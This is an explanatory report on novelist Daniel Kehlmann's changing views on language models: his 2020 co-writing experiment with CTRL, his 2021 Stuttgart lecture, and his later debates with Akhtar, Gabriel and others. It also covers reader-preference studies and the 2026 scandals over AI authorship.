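# Daniel Kehlmann on ChatGPT, machine creativity and the dangers of AI

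## Kehlmann's 2020 writing experiment and his statements since ChatGPT

Daniel Kehlmann is a German-Austrian novelist and playwright. He became internationally known with *Measuring the World* (2005), an ironic novel about the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt and the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. His later novels include *Tyll* (2017), *Lichtspiel* (2023, published in English as *The Director*) and *Afrika* (2026).

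In February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kehlmann travelled to California to write a short story with an AI program. He came home without a story, and in a lecture a year later he explained why he thought the program had failed. He has since withdrawn part of that explanation. Since 2024 he has also warned in speeches, essays and public discussions that AI endangers much more than novelists' livelihoods.

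### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train it on large amounts of text. During training, the program predicts each word from the words before it, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the actual word would get a higher probability next time. Nobody enters rules of grammar or a recipe for stories. The finished model can compute a probability for every possible continuation of any passage. ChatGPT and its competitor Claude are both based on models of this kind, which are trained further to hold conversations.

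Suppose the text so far runs "She put the kettle on the". The model might give "stove" a probability of 70 per cent, "table" 12, "fire" 8 and "lamp" a tiny fraction of one per cent (the figures are invented for illustration). The program picks one of these, say "stove", and attaches it to the text. Then it starts again with the longer passage, where "and" or a full stop now has good odds. A program that always took the likeliest word would answer the same opening with the same story every time. Most systems therefore draw at random according to the probabilities, so that "fire" turns up now and then and the story goes somewhere else. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps:

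P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The procedure has no separate step for planning an ending, so any plan would have to be part of computing the next word.

In *Mein Algorithmus und ich* ("My Algorithm and I", the printed version of his lecture), Kehlmann (2021) explains the same step to a lay audience with the German word "Ich", meaning "I". The verbs for "think", "believe" and "go" often follow "Ich", those for "poison" and "tie" follow it less often, and "lamp" or "Erlkönig", the elf king of Goethe's ballad, hardly ever does. He asks his listeners to imagine a dictionary that lists, for each word, the odds of every other word coming next. No one could print such a book and no laptop could store it, but the big data companies can handle it easily.

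He admits in a footnote that this is a gross simplification. A dictionary of that kind takes only the previous word into account, and text made with it stops making sense within a line. An actual language model computes its odds from the whole preceding passage, up to some maximum length, so even an early one could stay with the same garden or the same two characters for a while.

### The experiment in California

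Open Austria, an Austrian institution in San Francisco, invited Kehlmann to write with a powerful language program developed by a cloud-computing firm. The questions were whether the program could invent stories, whether a writer could use it as a tool, and whether the result could be published as real literature rather than as a curiosity. Kehlmann writes that he accepted immediately, because if the technology was about to make his profession superfluous, he would at least be the first to know.

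On 14 February 2020 Kehlmann flew from New York to San Francisco on his way to Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley. His host, an Austrian diplomat, had invited several specialists to dinner to give him a crash course in artificial intelligence. Kehlmann had read books on the subject, but he realised only slowly that he still pictured AI the way films do, as a person in a metal costume: the android C-3PO, the computer HAL, or the artificial woman in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* who opens her eyes when someone throws a switch.

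Kehlmann does not name the program in the opening pages of the booklet. Two accounts of the lecture identify it as CTRL, a language model that researchers at the software company Salesforce had released in 2019: *An algorithm as co-author*, from the University of Stuttgart, and *First Stuttgart "Zukunftsrede" Explores the Border between Humans and Computers*, from the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS). According to the university's account, a company invited Kehlmann, but he credits Open Austria with the invitation. The two versions are easy to reconcile, since the company supplied the program and Open Austria the idea, and Kehlmann's is more detailed.

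Kehlmann and CTRL took turns adding a sentence to a story. One story began with Kehlmann's line "It was a beautiful day in summer." CTRL continued with sunshine on the grass and flowers of a garden, then added that there were "no birds to sing or insects to hum". The sunny garden is predictable, but the absence of birds makes a reader want to know what has happened to them. Kehlmann told his Stuttgart audience that at unexpected turns like this he always hoped for a resolution, against his better judgment. He also found it hard not to edit the program's sentences.

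The resolutions did not come. In the roundtable *AI and the Future of Writing* (Akhtar, Kehlmann and colleagues, 2026), Kehlmann recalled that the exchange worked for two to three pages before the program started freezing or repeating itself. HLRS also reports that the software crashed and could not maintain narrative continuity. Attempts at poems and drama also produced only fragments.

The maximum length mentioned above was probably part of the cause. Models of CTRL's generation could process only a short stretch of text at a time, so after a few pages the opening of a story no longer influenced the next sentence. Repetition occurs because a phrase becomes more likely to appear again once it is in the text, and each repeat increases that likelihood.

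In 2026 Kehlmann said that he could not write a good short story with CTRL, nor even a mediocre one, "but something close to mediocre". He still found it astonishing by the standards of early 2020, and for a while he used it as a party trick. Austria Kultur International's *Kehlmann in CTRL* records an April event, without giving the year, at which he wrote a short story with the program in front of an audience and discussed literature and AI with the researcher Bryan McCann.

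### The verdict of the Stuttgart lecture

Kehlmann described the experiment on 9 February 2021 in the first of a new series of Stuttgart lectures on the future. Because of the pandemic, he spoke online from the city's Literaturhaus. Klett-Cotta published the text on 18 March as a 64-page booklet, according to the bookseller jpc's page for *Mein Algorithmus und ich*.

Kehlmann called CTRL an "effective master of the beginning", in the University of Stuttgart's English rendering, and found that it tended toward the fragmentary and surreal. "Clearly, the Kafkaesque is more to CTRL's liking than Dickens," he remarked. He thought even the dialogue, in which characters failed to answer one another, might be realistic, since people talk past each other all the time. His joke about Kafka and Dickens also fairly describes which kinds of writing can work when the writer forgets what came earlier. A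 dream or a sketch can do without consequences, but a Dickens plot requires both author and reader to remember in chapter forty what somebody did in chapter two.

The program could not keep the thread of a story. Kehlmann saw a deeper lack behind this, and he argued for it from the way the program works. One can solve a problem, he says, by insight or by estimating what is likely to happen. Someone asked for the shortest way home may describe it from knowledge of the streets, or may predict which way a person with local knowledge would take, and arrive at the same route. Translation works the same way in his account. A person with enough statistics could predict what a competent translator would write without knowing the language, but only because millions of human translations already exist to count. The predictive program has no idea what its result means, or even what "meaning" and "idea"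 are. A story-writing program therefore predicts how a story might go on without knowing what the story is about or what a story is.

Kehlmann then turns to consciousness. His favorite definition, familiar from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a thing is conscious if it is *like something* to be that thing. It is like something to be his son, the chancellor or a policeman in the street, but not to be a pepper mill. Film-makers have taught audiences to put computers in the first group, and people already tend to see human features in things, such as faces in clouds. He argues that anyone who deals with an actual algorithm gradually understands that it belongs with the pepper mill, because it solves problems without any inner experience, and that this makes it far stranger than HAL.

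Kehlmann's experience of writing with CTRL and his argument about how it worked supported each other. He said in his Stuttgart lecture that he never formed an emotional relationship with CTRL because it could not even simulate consciousness convincingly. He called it a machine for secondary exploitation, living off the books and tweets that people had put online, but he also found something "magical" in it and compared its appearance on his screen to a genie leaving a bottle. The writer Philipp Schönthaler later used Kehlmann's trip as the starting point for an essay. According to its publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin, he argues that people now understand computers less through logic and mathematics than through a popular romanticism. Kehlmann's genie comparison fits that reading rather well, even though the main purpose of his lecture was to demystify the technology.

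In Kehlmann's route example, if insight and prediction lead to the same route, nobody can tell from the route which one produced it. He did not need to face this difficulty in 2021. It hardly arose with CTRL, because the output broke down within pages and a reader could see that something was missing. If a program wrote stories that held together, only the argument about its mechanism would be left to distinguish prediction from insight.

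In the discussion after the lecture, Michael Resch, the director of the computing centre, asked what separates a computer that proposes new text on the basis of old text from a novelist who has learned by reading other novelists. According to HLRS, Kehlmann conceded that even the most creative artists only occasionally have an original idea and that human consciousness itself often runs mechanically. Resch still thought that more computing power would not give a program the context it lacked. Because he believed intelligence requires consciousness, he proposed the term "artificial rationality", which Kehlmann liked and said he would adopt.

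Kehlmann was judging CTRL, a model from 2019. His observation that it lost the plot could not show what later models would do, but he meant his claim that a predicting machine does not understand to apply to any program of that type. He told Akhtar and colleagues that CTRL was "ridiculous" compared with today's systems, and he has had the booklet withdrawn from sale.

### His statements since ChatGPT

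ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The main sources for Kehlmann's statements on AI since then date from 2024 to 2026, and some are better evidence than others. The Guardian essay is his own text, and the Yale conversation is available as an edited transcript. This report relies on a reviewer's quotations for the Chancellery speech and on the organisers' announcements for the two discussions with Markus Gabriel. The announcements give the occasion and subject of the discussions but not how the argument went.

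- July 2024, Berlin: At a cultural ceremony in the Federal Chancellery, Kehlmann warned of dangers from AI to democracy as well as to the creative professions. Dietschreit (2025), in *Panik wäre angebrachter*, a review of Kehlmann's collected essays and speeches, quotes several passages and takes its title ("Panic would be more appropriate") from one of them.

- 2024, The Guardian: Kehlmann published a related essay in English.

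- 1 October 2024, New York: He held a panel discussion with Gabriel, a German philosopher who works on reality and consciousness. It belonged to a week-long seminar on whether meaning and value set limits to what intelligence can process, as the announcement of the Institute for Philosophy and the New Humanities' *Panel Discussion with Daniel Kehlmann and Markus Gabriel* explains.

- March 2025, Berlin: In a conversation on stage he made forecasts about the future of writers and their readers.

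- 23 June 2025, Cologne: He met Gabriel again at the philosophy festival phil.cologne, to discuss what AI means for creativity, society and democracy. The organisers presented him as the author of the 2021 booklet and quoted a warning from him: "At this point we can still do something about it", though probably not for much longer.

- 8 April 2026, Yale University: Kehlmann talked about AI and writing with the playwright Ayad Akhtar, the poet and critic Meghan O'Rourke and the journalist James Surowiecki. The Yale Review published the conversation on 8 June. Asked at the start to describe his relationship to AI, he answered Akhtar and colleagues that it was not a stable one, because he was still finding out what AI is and what it can do.

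- 20 September 2026, German radio: He gave an interview of almost an hour and a half. The summary of Deutschlandfunk's *Daniel Kehlmann über seinen Ruhm, das Schicksal seines Vaters und sein Leben* (2026) lists his fame, his father, politics and life in New York as its subjects, and does not mention AI.

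## Whether language models can write and think

At Yale in April 2026, Kehlmann told Akhtar and colleagues that his booklet about CTRL now feels "five hundred years old". He said so much had happened technically since 2021 that he had asked the publisher to take it out of circulation, and the publisher did. He did not say when, but the phil.cologne festival still listed the booklet for his appearance in June 2025, so the publisher probably withdrew it after that. A festival programme is weak evidence, though, that a booklet is still in circulation.

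Kehlmann did not say which of the booklet's arguments he now rejects. The booklet made several independent ones: that a language model cannot hold a story together, that it understands nothing, and that it has no inner experience. He has dropped the claim about stories and most of the claim about understanding, and he no longer takes a position on inner experience.

### Competent prose

CTRL broke down after two or three pages. Current models do not, so Kehlmann could hardly have kept his old verdict on stories. The quality of their writing is harder to judge, and his views on it have varied. On 1 June 2024, having just made a television series about Kafka with the director David Schalko, he told the Berlin newspaper taz that no AI can imitate Kafka's language. This need not contradict his Stuttgart joke about CTRL's Kafkaesque tendencies, since Kafka narrates odd events in exact, almost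 bureaucratic sentences and never loses track of them. According to Dietschreit, Kehlmann warned a month later in the Chancellery speech that AI could establish a new concept of art.

In *The Future Of Art*, Mäder describes an evening in March 2025 when Kehlmann and Akhtar tried out language models on stage at the Deutsches Theater in Berlin. Akhtar had already used one for his play *McNeal*, about a famous novelist who turns to AI. Mäder reports that Akhtar spent two years training a model to write in his style and had to work extremely hard for individual sentences. At Yale, Akhtar said that a bot wrote the end of the play's last speech. Kehlmann translated *McNeal* into German, presumably including the bot's lines.

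Akhtar also told the Yale audience about a group in Hollywood that had been trying to get a GPT model to write a television pilot. By April 2023 they had a thirty-minute script. Akhtar found it the most compelling script he had read in a while and did not know how to do what it did. He phoned Kehlmann and told him they had three years left. Both men were still working as writers when they spoke at Yale about three years later. The story gives one reader's impression of a script that several people had worked to obtain, and *McNeal* took even more human labour. Both cases show that a determined person can get good pages out of a model, but they are poor evidence of what it would write without that effort.

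When Akhtar said that AI was already writing television shows, Kehlmann replied rather offhandedly that this was possible, but that most shows were formulaic anyway. He has not said whether a model can write a good novel, but he said that he would not want to read a novel written by one, because for him art depends on a human being speaking to him.

O'Rourke said that some AI companies try to improve their models' style by advertising for prize-winning or best-selling writers, who apparently choose the better of two answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen one. One writer said he was told to mark down any answer with three exclamation points, even though it was often the better of the two. "What a sad job," Kehlmann said. If the writer's account is typical, some of the blandness of machine prose comes from how people grade it, and different grading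 could change that.

The wider German book trade has since taken up the question of quality. Die Zeit's *Literatur und KI* (2026) asked in June whether the machine already writes better. In *Der Riemann-Moment*, Tischer (2026) calls AI the dominant theme of that October's Frankfurt Book Fair and asks whether it already produces texts of literary value without anyone noticing.

### The argument from automatic speech

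Kehlmann has turned against his inference of 2021 that a program which predicts cannot understand. At Yale he said it was too easy to dismiss a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a program that strings words together by probability without any grasp of what they mean. He did not set out his reasons in steps, but they amount to this argument:

1. A language model produces sensible talk from language alone. Its training gives it sentences about kettles and no contact with a kettle.
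2. People also produce much of their everyday talk on autopilot, with one familiar phrase bringing up the next.
3. Nobody concludes from this that people do not think.
4. So the fact that a model "only predicts the next word" does not show that it is not thinking.

In his 2024 Guardian essay, Kehlmann gave small talk as his example of talking on autopilot. He connected it with what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called "idle talk" (*Gerede*), in which people repeat what is generally said about a thing without having looked into it themselves. At Yale he said that he too feels like a language model building sentences in everyday situations when he is not really paying attention.

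He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. When an interviewer objected that these programs do not think and merely predict the next word, Hinton asked, "So how do you come up with your next word?" Kehlmann said he has been asking himself this a lot. People who say that machines *only* predict seem to imply that they know what humans do instead, which hardly anyone can explain. Hinton's question exposes this gap, though it is not an argument.

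Kehlmann had already conceded to Michael Resch after the Stuttgart lecture that human speech has a mechanical side, but at the time he drew no conclusion about CTRL from it. The mechanical side of speech was a curiosity while the program's stories were incoherent, and it became a reason to doubt his old argument once programs could talk sensibly.

The obvious problem with Kehlmann's new argument is that different procedures can give the same result, as in his own example of finding the route home. A model and a bored dinner guest can likewise make the same remark about the weather but produce it in different ways. Kehlmann's evidence that they produce it in the same way is how talking feels to him. That is a poor guide, because speakers also apply grammar without noticing it. A person who speaks without paying attention isn't necessarily choosing each word from a list of probabilities.

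In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue from the patterns in human language use that language models do not understand. On such a view, a model's sentences make sense because the people who wrote its training texts meant something by them. This would explain Kehlmann's first step, in which language alone produces sensible talk, without assuming that the machine thinks.

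Small talk is also the most favourable example he could have picked. A dinner guest can get by on stock phrases until the neighbour mentions that his wife has died, and then the guest has to think about what to say. Novelists have to do that for most of their working day. They cross out a sentence that sounds right because the character would not say it, or because it gives away something the reader should learn a hundred pages later. Even if all small talk were next-word prediction, it would not follow that writing a novel is.

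Kehlmann's conclusion still holds, because he claims only that one popular argument against machine thinking fails. A better reason for this conclusion than small talk is that "predicting the next word" describes a program's task without specifying how the program performs it. A program that reliably continues "17 times 24 is" with "408" must have stored the answer or have some way of working it out, and "prediction" could describe either. The word is also no longer quite right, since the grading that O'Rourke described moves a model away from the most likely continuation and toward the one that people prefer. To find out whether a model does anything that deserves to be called thought, one would have to examine its computation or test it on problems that stock phrases cannot solve.

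### A humiliation of Freud's kind

In the booklet, Kehlmann had put the story-writing program in the same class as the navigation app on his phone, which, he wrote, does not know the quickest way home because it does not know anything. When James Surowiecki asked him at Yale how dealing with a language model differs from using Google Maps, Kehlmann drew on Sigmund Freud in his answer.

Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human vanity. People learned that the earth is not the centre of the cosmos, that they descend from animals, and that they are not masters of their own minds. Great inventions such as the steam engine, the aeroplane and the first computers had the opposite effect, because they showed what the human mind can do. Kehlmann considers AI both one of the great scientific achievements and a humiliation on the level of the first two on Freud's list. He finds it humiliating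 because language seemed to be the proof of a mind, and now language can apparently be made out of language. He added that the people building AI are not philosophically equipped for the size of their achievement, and that he is still waiting for philosophers to help him with it.

The comparison depends on the argument from automatic speech. Copernicus and Darwin made discoveries about the earth and about people, but a talking machine reveals something about people only if they talk in a similar way, and Kehlmann has little evidence that they do. A smaller humiliation does not depend on that similarity. Human writing has turned out to be so regular that a program can continue it plausibly on almost any subject, which few writers would have believed in 2020.

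O'Rourke accepted that AI moves people out of the centre in this Copernican sense, but she urged careful language because many earlier technologies have also upended how societies organise themselves. She agreed with Kehlmann about the people building AI. A cofounder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has compared the present understanding of AI to the Wright brothers' understanding of flight, except that a fleet of jumbo jets is already in the air.

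### Understanding without experience

When Surowiecki asked whether he regards AI as an intelligence, Kehlmann replied that it is very hard to define understanding and intelligence in a way that excludes what these systems now do. Although he was talking about definitions, he conceded much of what he had denied in 2021.

His view had already shifted somewhat by June 2025, when he met Markus Gabriel in Cologne. Das Goetheanum's *we do not know*, a report of the discussion in the weekly of the Anthroposophical Society, credits him with an example about Cornish, a Celtic language that a few hundred people speak. Someone asked a model to speak Cornish and it managed, although according to Kehlmann the internet holds hardly any Cornish apart from a dictionary. He took this as a sign that the ability cannot come from the data alone. The example certainly counts against his booklet's account of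 machine translation, but it proves less than he suggested. Cornish has medieval religious plays, a modern revival movement and its own edition of Wikipedia, and there is far more text in its relatives Welsh and Breton. The model may have pieced its sentences together from these sources. That would not mean it understood nothing, since a linguist would work in much the same way.

Kehlmann also said in Cologne that more data and faster processing make results improve exponentially, and that no one knows exactly why. "Exponentially" is too strong, because accuracy in predicting text rises slowly and steadily even as developers multiply the data and computing power, though particular skills can appear rather suddenly.

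Gabriel defined AI systems as simulations of intelligent behaviour. He said a simulation often lacks what matters in the original, since nobody relaxes by pointing at a Mediterranean beach on a map. But he suspected that thinking is an exception, and Das Goetheanum quotes him as saying, "These things think." The idea has some force, because a simulated calculation gives a real result and perhaps thinking is more like calculation than like a beach.

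The moderator, Simone Miller, asked about a richer notion of intelligence that includes adapting to an environment and surviving in it. Gabriel quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's line that computers "don't give a damn", and asked whether something that cannot *have* a problem can be intelligent, if intelligence is the ability to solve problems. He did not rely on this objection, however, and asked instead whether processing thoughts isn't already thinking. The report uses Gottlob Frege to represent the view that only living beings think, and Hegel to represent the view that there is thinking as such. Neither speaker wanted to decide between them, but Gabriel thought Hegel's view looked promising, which made him more Kehlmann's ally than his opponent on this question. The weekly's movement has long been interested in thought that is free of the body, so the emphasis on Hegel may come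 partly from the reporter.

Akhtar disagreed more firmly. He said at Yale that human language comes out of experience and helps people explain and develop it, while a computer's language connects only to context, the enormous quantity of other language around it. He expects that a language model will never get from context to experience, though the context may become almost infinite. This matters for fiction because a long narrative gets its structure from what the reader goes through while reading, and Akhtar finds that the models cannot meaningfully understand what that is like.

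His own Hollywood story complicates this, since a model that has never been gripped by a story wrote the script that gripped him. He could answer that half an hour of television is not long-form fiction, and that a program can learn the tricks of suspense from scripts by people who have had that experience. That answer would preserve the distinction, but it would also mean that readers often cannot tell whether a text came from experience. Akhtar also observed that Claude shows the mental biases that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found in people, such as overconfidence and being swayed by how a question is framed. This likeness could also come from the training texts, since people with these biases wrote them.

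Kehlmann and Akhtar disagree partly about what "understanding" means. Kehlmann considers it an ability, like intelligence, so he judges the systems by what they do. Akhtar thinks it requires lived experience, which no level of performance could provide.

### Consciousness

The booklet states firmly that an algorithm is an entity "ohne Innenseite", without an inside. Das Goetheanum reports that in Cologne, Kehlmann and Gabriel denied that AI is conscious but did not want to make a final judgment. By April 2026, Kehlmann would no longer say whether AI is conscious. He told Akhtar and colleagues that consciousness is a different matter from intelligence, and that "I do not dare have an opinion on that."

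The separation makes sense on the definition he used in Stuttgart, because a thing's achievements don't settle whether there is something it is like to be that thing. In 2021 he trusted practical experience to show that nobody was there. Current models give many users the opposite impression. If such impressions were never good evidence, they support neither conclusion, and the consistent position is to withhold judgment.

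O'Rourke told the Yale audience that she had asked Claude what it thought of humans and the way they use it. Claude replied that it might not be real but she was, and that in her place it would not want to treat such exchanges as disposable, because her time is limited. She found this one of the more interesting things anyone had said to her about AI. Claude seems to come alive when she talks to it about poetry. But she believes that she projects the meaning onto it, and that it lacks the soul and the "messy, embodied human search for meaning" of people, who learn in the physical world and die.

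Work by the linguists Ekkehard Felder and Marcel Kückelhaus supports her suspicion of the first person. In studies of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, presented in Heidelberg University's *In Conversation* (2025), they identified phrases that make a model look like a conscious, living partner. Such phrasing explains why users believe a model has an inner life, but it cannot show that the model lacks one.

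In Cologne, Miller objected that consciousness could not arise without a body and senses, however impressive the data processing. Kehlmann pointed out that Google already uses robots to generate experiences of having a body, and multiplies them by simulation. He asked whether one might teach a machine the "embodied being-in-the-world" that belongs to our idea of consciousness. Robots could provide the sensations of movement and touch that text leaves out, although a computer scientist told O'Rourke that the body's movement in space has been among the hardest things to teach the models. It is less clear how a robot would acquire a reason to care what happens to it, which is what Haugeland found missing.

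Kehlmann keeps an emotional distance from language models. This was easy with CTRL, but he said at Yale that whenever one of today's models tries to engage him emotionally, he tells it not to.

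## What he expects for writers and readers

Competition from machine-written novels is among Kehlmann's lesser worries about AI. In April 2026 he told Akhtar and colleagues that "Will it write better novels than me?" did not seem a pressing question next to what AI may do to jobs, politics and public information. He said people were reading less anyway, so novelists had reason to worry about their livelihoods even without AI.

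### Art as one person speaking to another

Kehlmann's calm comes from his view that art of any kind is bound up with "the idea that a human being is speaking to me". Suppose a story about a father's death moves a reader, who then learns that a program wrote it. The words are the same, but nobody chose them to tell the reader something. On Kehlmann's view, the reader has lost a large part of what he wanted from the story.

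This is a claim about what readers want, and it doesn't depend on machines writing badly. "I do not want to read good novels written by AI," he said at Yale, which allows that such novels may exist. Better models made his old verdict on CTRL's stories out of date, but better prose can't refute a preference for human authors. The claim would be wrong if most people happily read novels they knew were written by machines, because Kehlmann would then have described only his own taste.

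Meghan O'Rourke made a narrower claim in the same conversation. She said many people read to encounter a particular consciousness, because reading brings them closer to another person's mind than anything else does. Big Hollywood films offer spectacle and genre elements, which AI can copy more easily, so she expects commercial production and art made for its own sake to become more separate. Her version is more plausible, since many people who buy crime novels read for the plot and soon forget who wrote them.

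As Kehlmann words it, the reader needs only the *idea* that a human being is speaking, and a false name on the cover supplies that idea as well as a true one until somebody exposes it. The need he describes therefore protects novelists only as long as readers can find out who wrote a book.

### Why he does not let a model write for him

At Yale, James Surowiecki reminded Kehlmann of his earlier remark, "I just like writing", which Surowiecki often thinks of when he talks to students about AI. Kehlmann confirmed it. He understands why people in many situations are tempted to let a model write for them, but he doesn't feel that temptation because he is happy to be a writer and enjoys the work.

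When asked whether people should use AI, Kehlmann said that there is no "should", but that those who don't will probably be at a disadvantage in many situations. An established novelist can accept that disadvantage more easily than most, while a copywriter paid by the piece may like writing just as much and still have to use AI.

### Akhtar's *McNeal*

His friend Ayad Akhtar, by contrast, used a model while working on *McNeal*. The play's hero, Jacob McNeal, is a Nobel Prize-winning novelist in the near future who is dying of cirrhosis of the liver. In Mäder's account, he is still caught up in destructive past relationships when a new technology lets him produce a high-quality first draft of a novel in two days. He says that seeing the pages come out of the printer was "like watching the last iceberg sink off ...", and then he tries to kill himself. The audience gradually begins to suspect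 that AI has long since taken over the text and is keeping the main character alive. By then they no longer know who is speaking to them, which ought to trouble them on Kehlmann's view of art.

Akhtar told the Yale audience that he wrote the play because so few people now read deeply that the author is dying anyway. He decided to kill off the kind of author everybody already wanted dead, "the old white guy". He said the play came out of six or seven months of intensive work with language models. Mäder's figure of two years probably includes his later experiments. When Surowiecki asked whether using AI differed from the borrowing that writers have always done, Akhtar replied that Shakespeare stole 70 per cent of the words in *King Lear* from an older play. That figure is far too high, although Shakespeare did take much of the plot.

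The first production opened at Lincoln Center Theater in New York in 2024, with Robert Downey Jr. on stage for the first time in more than 40 years, according to *The Playwright in the Age of AI* (Goldberg, 2024). On the morning of the opening, The Atlantic published an interview in which Akhtar talked about using AI for the play. New York's critics panned the play, and he attributes part of their hostility to the interview. He said the production still beat the theatre's box-office record by $500,000 and drew many young people. Because a film star played the lead, ticket sales are poor evidence of whether audiences mind lines written by a bot.

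In 2023, after reading an AI-generated television script, Akhtar told Kehlmann that writers had "three years left". Akhtar explained the script's appeal by comparing it to his phone, which he is always reaching for without knowing why. He was describing its hold on his attention more than its literary merit, and Kehlmann has come to fear that kind of competition most.

### Novels, screenplays and the stage

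Kehlmann's first forecasts after ChatGPT concerned screenwriters. In his 2024 Guardian essay he wrote that AI could already generate screenplays and improve existing ones, and he worried about what this would mean for people who write them for a living. His view of art implies that screenwriters are less protected than novelists, because few viewers know who wrote the film they are watching. In Berlin the next spring, Akhtar went further and said that a large proportion of Hollywood and Netflix productions already relied on AI-based storytelling. Mäder reports no figures to support this.

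Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, moderated that Berlin conversation on 4 March 2025, and his two guests did not persuade him that AI might be good for art or society. Kehlmann, who hoped for regulation, predicted that literature made by humans would survive as a luxury segment with very small print runs. Small print runs make each copy more expensive. If editing, designing and typesetting a novel costs 20,000 euros (an invented figure), that adds two euros to each of 10,000 copies but twenty euros to each of 1,000. A publisher that loses most of its readers must therefore charge the remaining ones more or find a patron.

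At Yale thirteen months later, he said novelists will soon be where poets already are, working for a much smaller number of people. He expects the readers they lose to turn to other entertainment made by AI rather than to AI-generated literary fiction. Above all, he expects them to turn to artificial companions, "artificial people who know us really well" and who talk to their users all the time. Such a companion needs no literary talent to compete with a novel, because someone who spends the last hour before sleep talking to one is not reading during that hour.

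Both forecasts are of a small readership, but they imply different incomes for writers. Makers of luxury goods earn a good income from few buyers. Poetry collections are mostly cheap, and most poets live on teaching, prizes and readings. If the Yale comparison is the better guide, a typical novelist will need a second job. Neither forecast has a date more exact than "soon", and Kehlmann gave no figures for how much time companions will take from books. Television and phones have already taken some of that time, so it is credible that companions will too, but how much they will take is a guess.

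He is much more hopeful about the theatre. When Goldberg asked in Berlin which art form AI was least likely to take over, both guests named comedians and stage actors. Kehlmann repeated at Yale that anything performed in front of a live audience has a future. This follows from his view of art, since the audience can see that a human being is speaking. Live performance protects playwrights less than actors, because the audience can't see who wrote the lines. In *McNeal*, a living actor ends his last speech with sentences written by a bot.

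### What readers choose in experiments

Readers often like machine prose when they do not know its source, and some prefer it to human prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading American writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write excerpts of up to 450 words. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with the same training as the human writers, and 516 college-educated general readers, compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them.

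The result depended on how the researchers had prepared the models. When a model got only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the humans). General readers leaned toward the machine, at 1.82. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. After that, the trained readers judged the machine's excerpt better written in about 58 per cent of cases, and the general readers in about 70 per cent.

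The study used 450-word excerpts rather than whole novels, and its general readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Still, the models it tested were older than those on sale in 2026, so it probably understates what current ones can do. The results are bad news for any novelist who relies on being the better stylist. They don't test Kehlmann's claim, because readers who don't know who wrote a text cannot act on a wish for a human author.

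Testing that wish requires keeping the text the same and changing the name on it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine ways. They took thirty of these versions, had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each, and asked 556 people which passage better matched the intended style. People who saw no labels chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time. This fell to 47.8 per cent with correct labels and rose to 61.5 per cent when the labels were swapped, so that the AI passage carried Queneau's name.

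A human name therefore made a text more attractive, as Kehlmann would expect, but the effect was modest. Readers still chose the passage they knew was a machine's nearly half the time. They were also asked about matching a style, and someone can think the machine did that better without wanting to read more of its writing.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) asked about enjoyment directly. Their 254 American participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. The story appeared under a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a slight preference for human authors.

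The labels had a large effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6 minutes, and those who assumed more work tended to enjoy the story more. Participants with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those who liked AI showed no such reluctance. Kehlmann may well be right about readers with a low opinion of AI, but these ratings give little support to his claim as a description of readers in general.

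But none of the participants had to choose a book, pay for it and spend a weekend reading it. Kehlmann is talking about that choice, and people may give a generous rating to a two-minute story they would never have chosen to read.

### The quarrels of 2026

The question of who wrote a book caused repeated scandals in 2026. In the spring, the Polish Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk reportedly told an audience in Poznań that she sometimes asks an AI model, which she addresses as "darling", how a story might continue. Die Zeit reports that in the outcry that followed, people even asked whether she should lose the Nobel Prize. Tokarczuk then said it was a misunderstanding and that she used chatbots only for research. The Munich literary scholar Julian Schröter was surprised by the reaction, because plenty of writers had openly admitted to using AI in previous years.

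The next case involved Rowohlt, which publishes Kehlmann's novels. Critics accused Thélyson Orélien of using AI for *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel that was selling well. He denied it, according to ntv's *Verlag trennt sich von Autor Thélyson Orélien* (2026), but his publisher dropped him in October. His publisher conceded that it was still unclear how much AI had gone into the book, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Streit um Bestseller* (2026). Rowohlt stood by its planned translation for a long time but cancelled it in November, as Knipphals reported in *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (2026). Its stated reason was that undisclosed use of AI undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item on the website of a company that sells AI writing software.

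Rowohlt's reason is close to Kehlmann's view, but the case supports him only in part. Publishers made these decisions, and people had already bought the book before the accusation became a scandal. It is also hard to separate dislike of AI from dislike of being deceived. A French prize for books written openly with AI may help distinguish the two. Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) reported its launch in October, and Walter (2026), in *„Prix Pascal“ für KI-Literatur*, objected within days that the prize legitimises a technology that threatens literature.

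Better evidence for Kehlmann's view comes from Coral Hart, a writer at the other end of the market. She says she has produced 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names. Entangled Text reports that she advises other authors to keep quiet about using AI, which makes sense only if she expects readers to mind.

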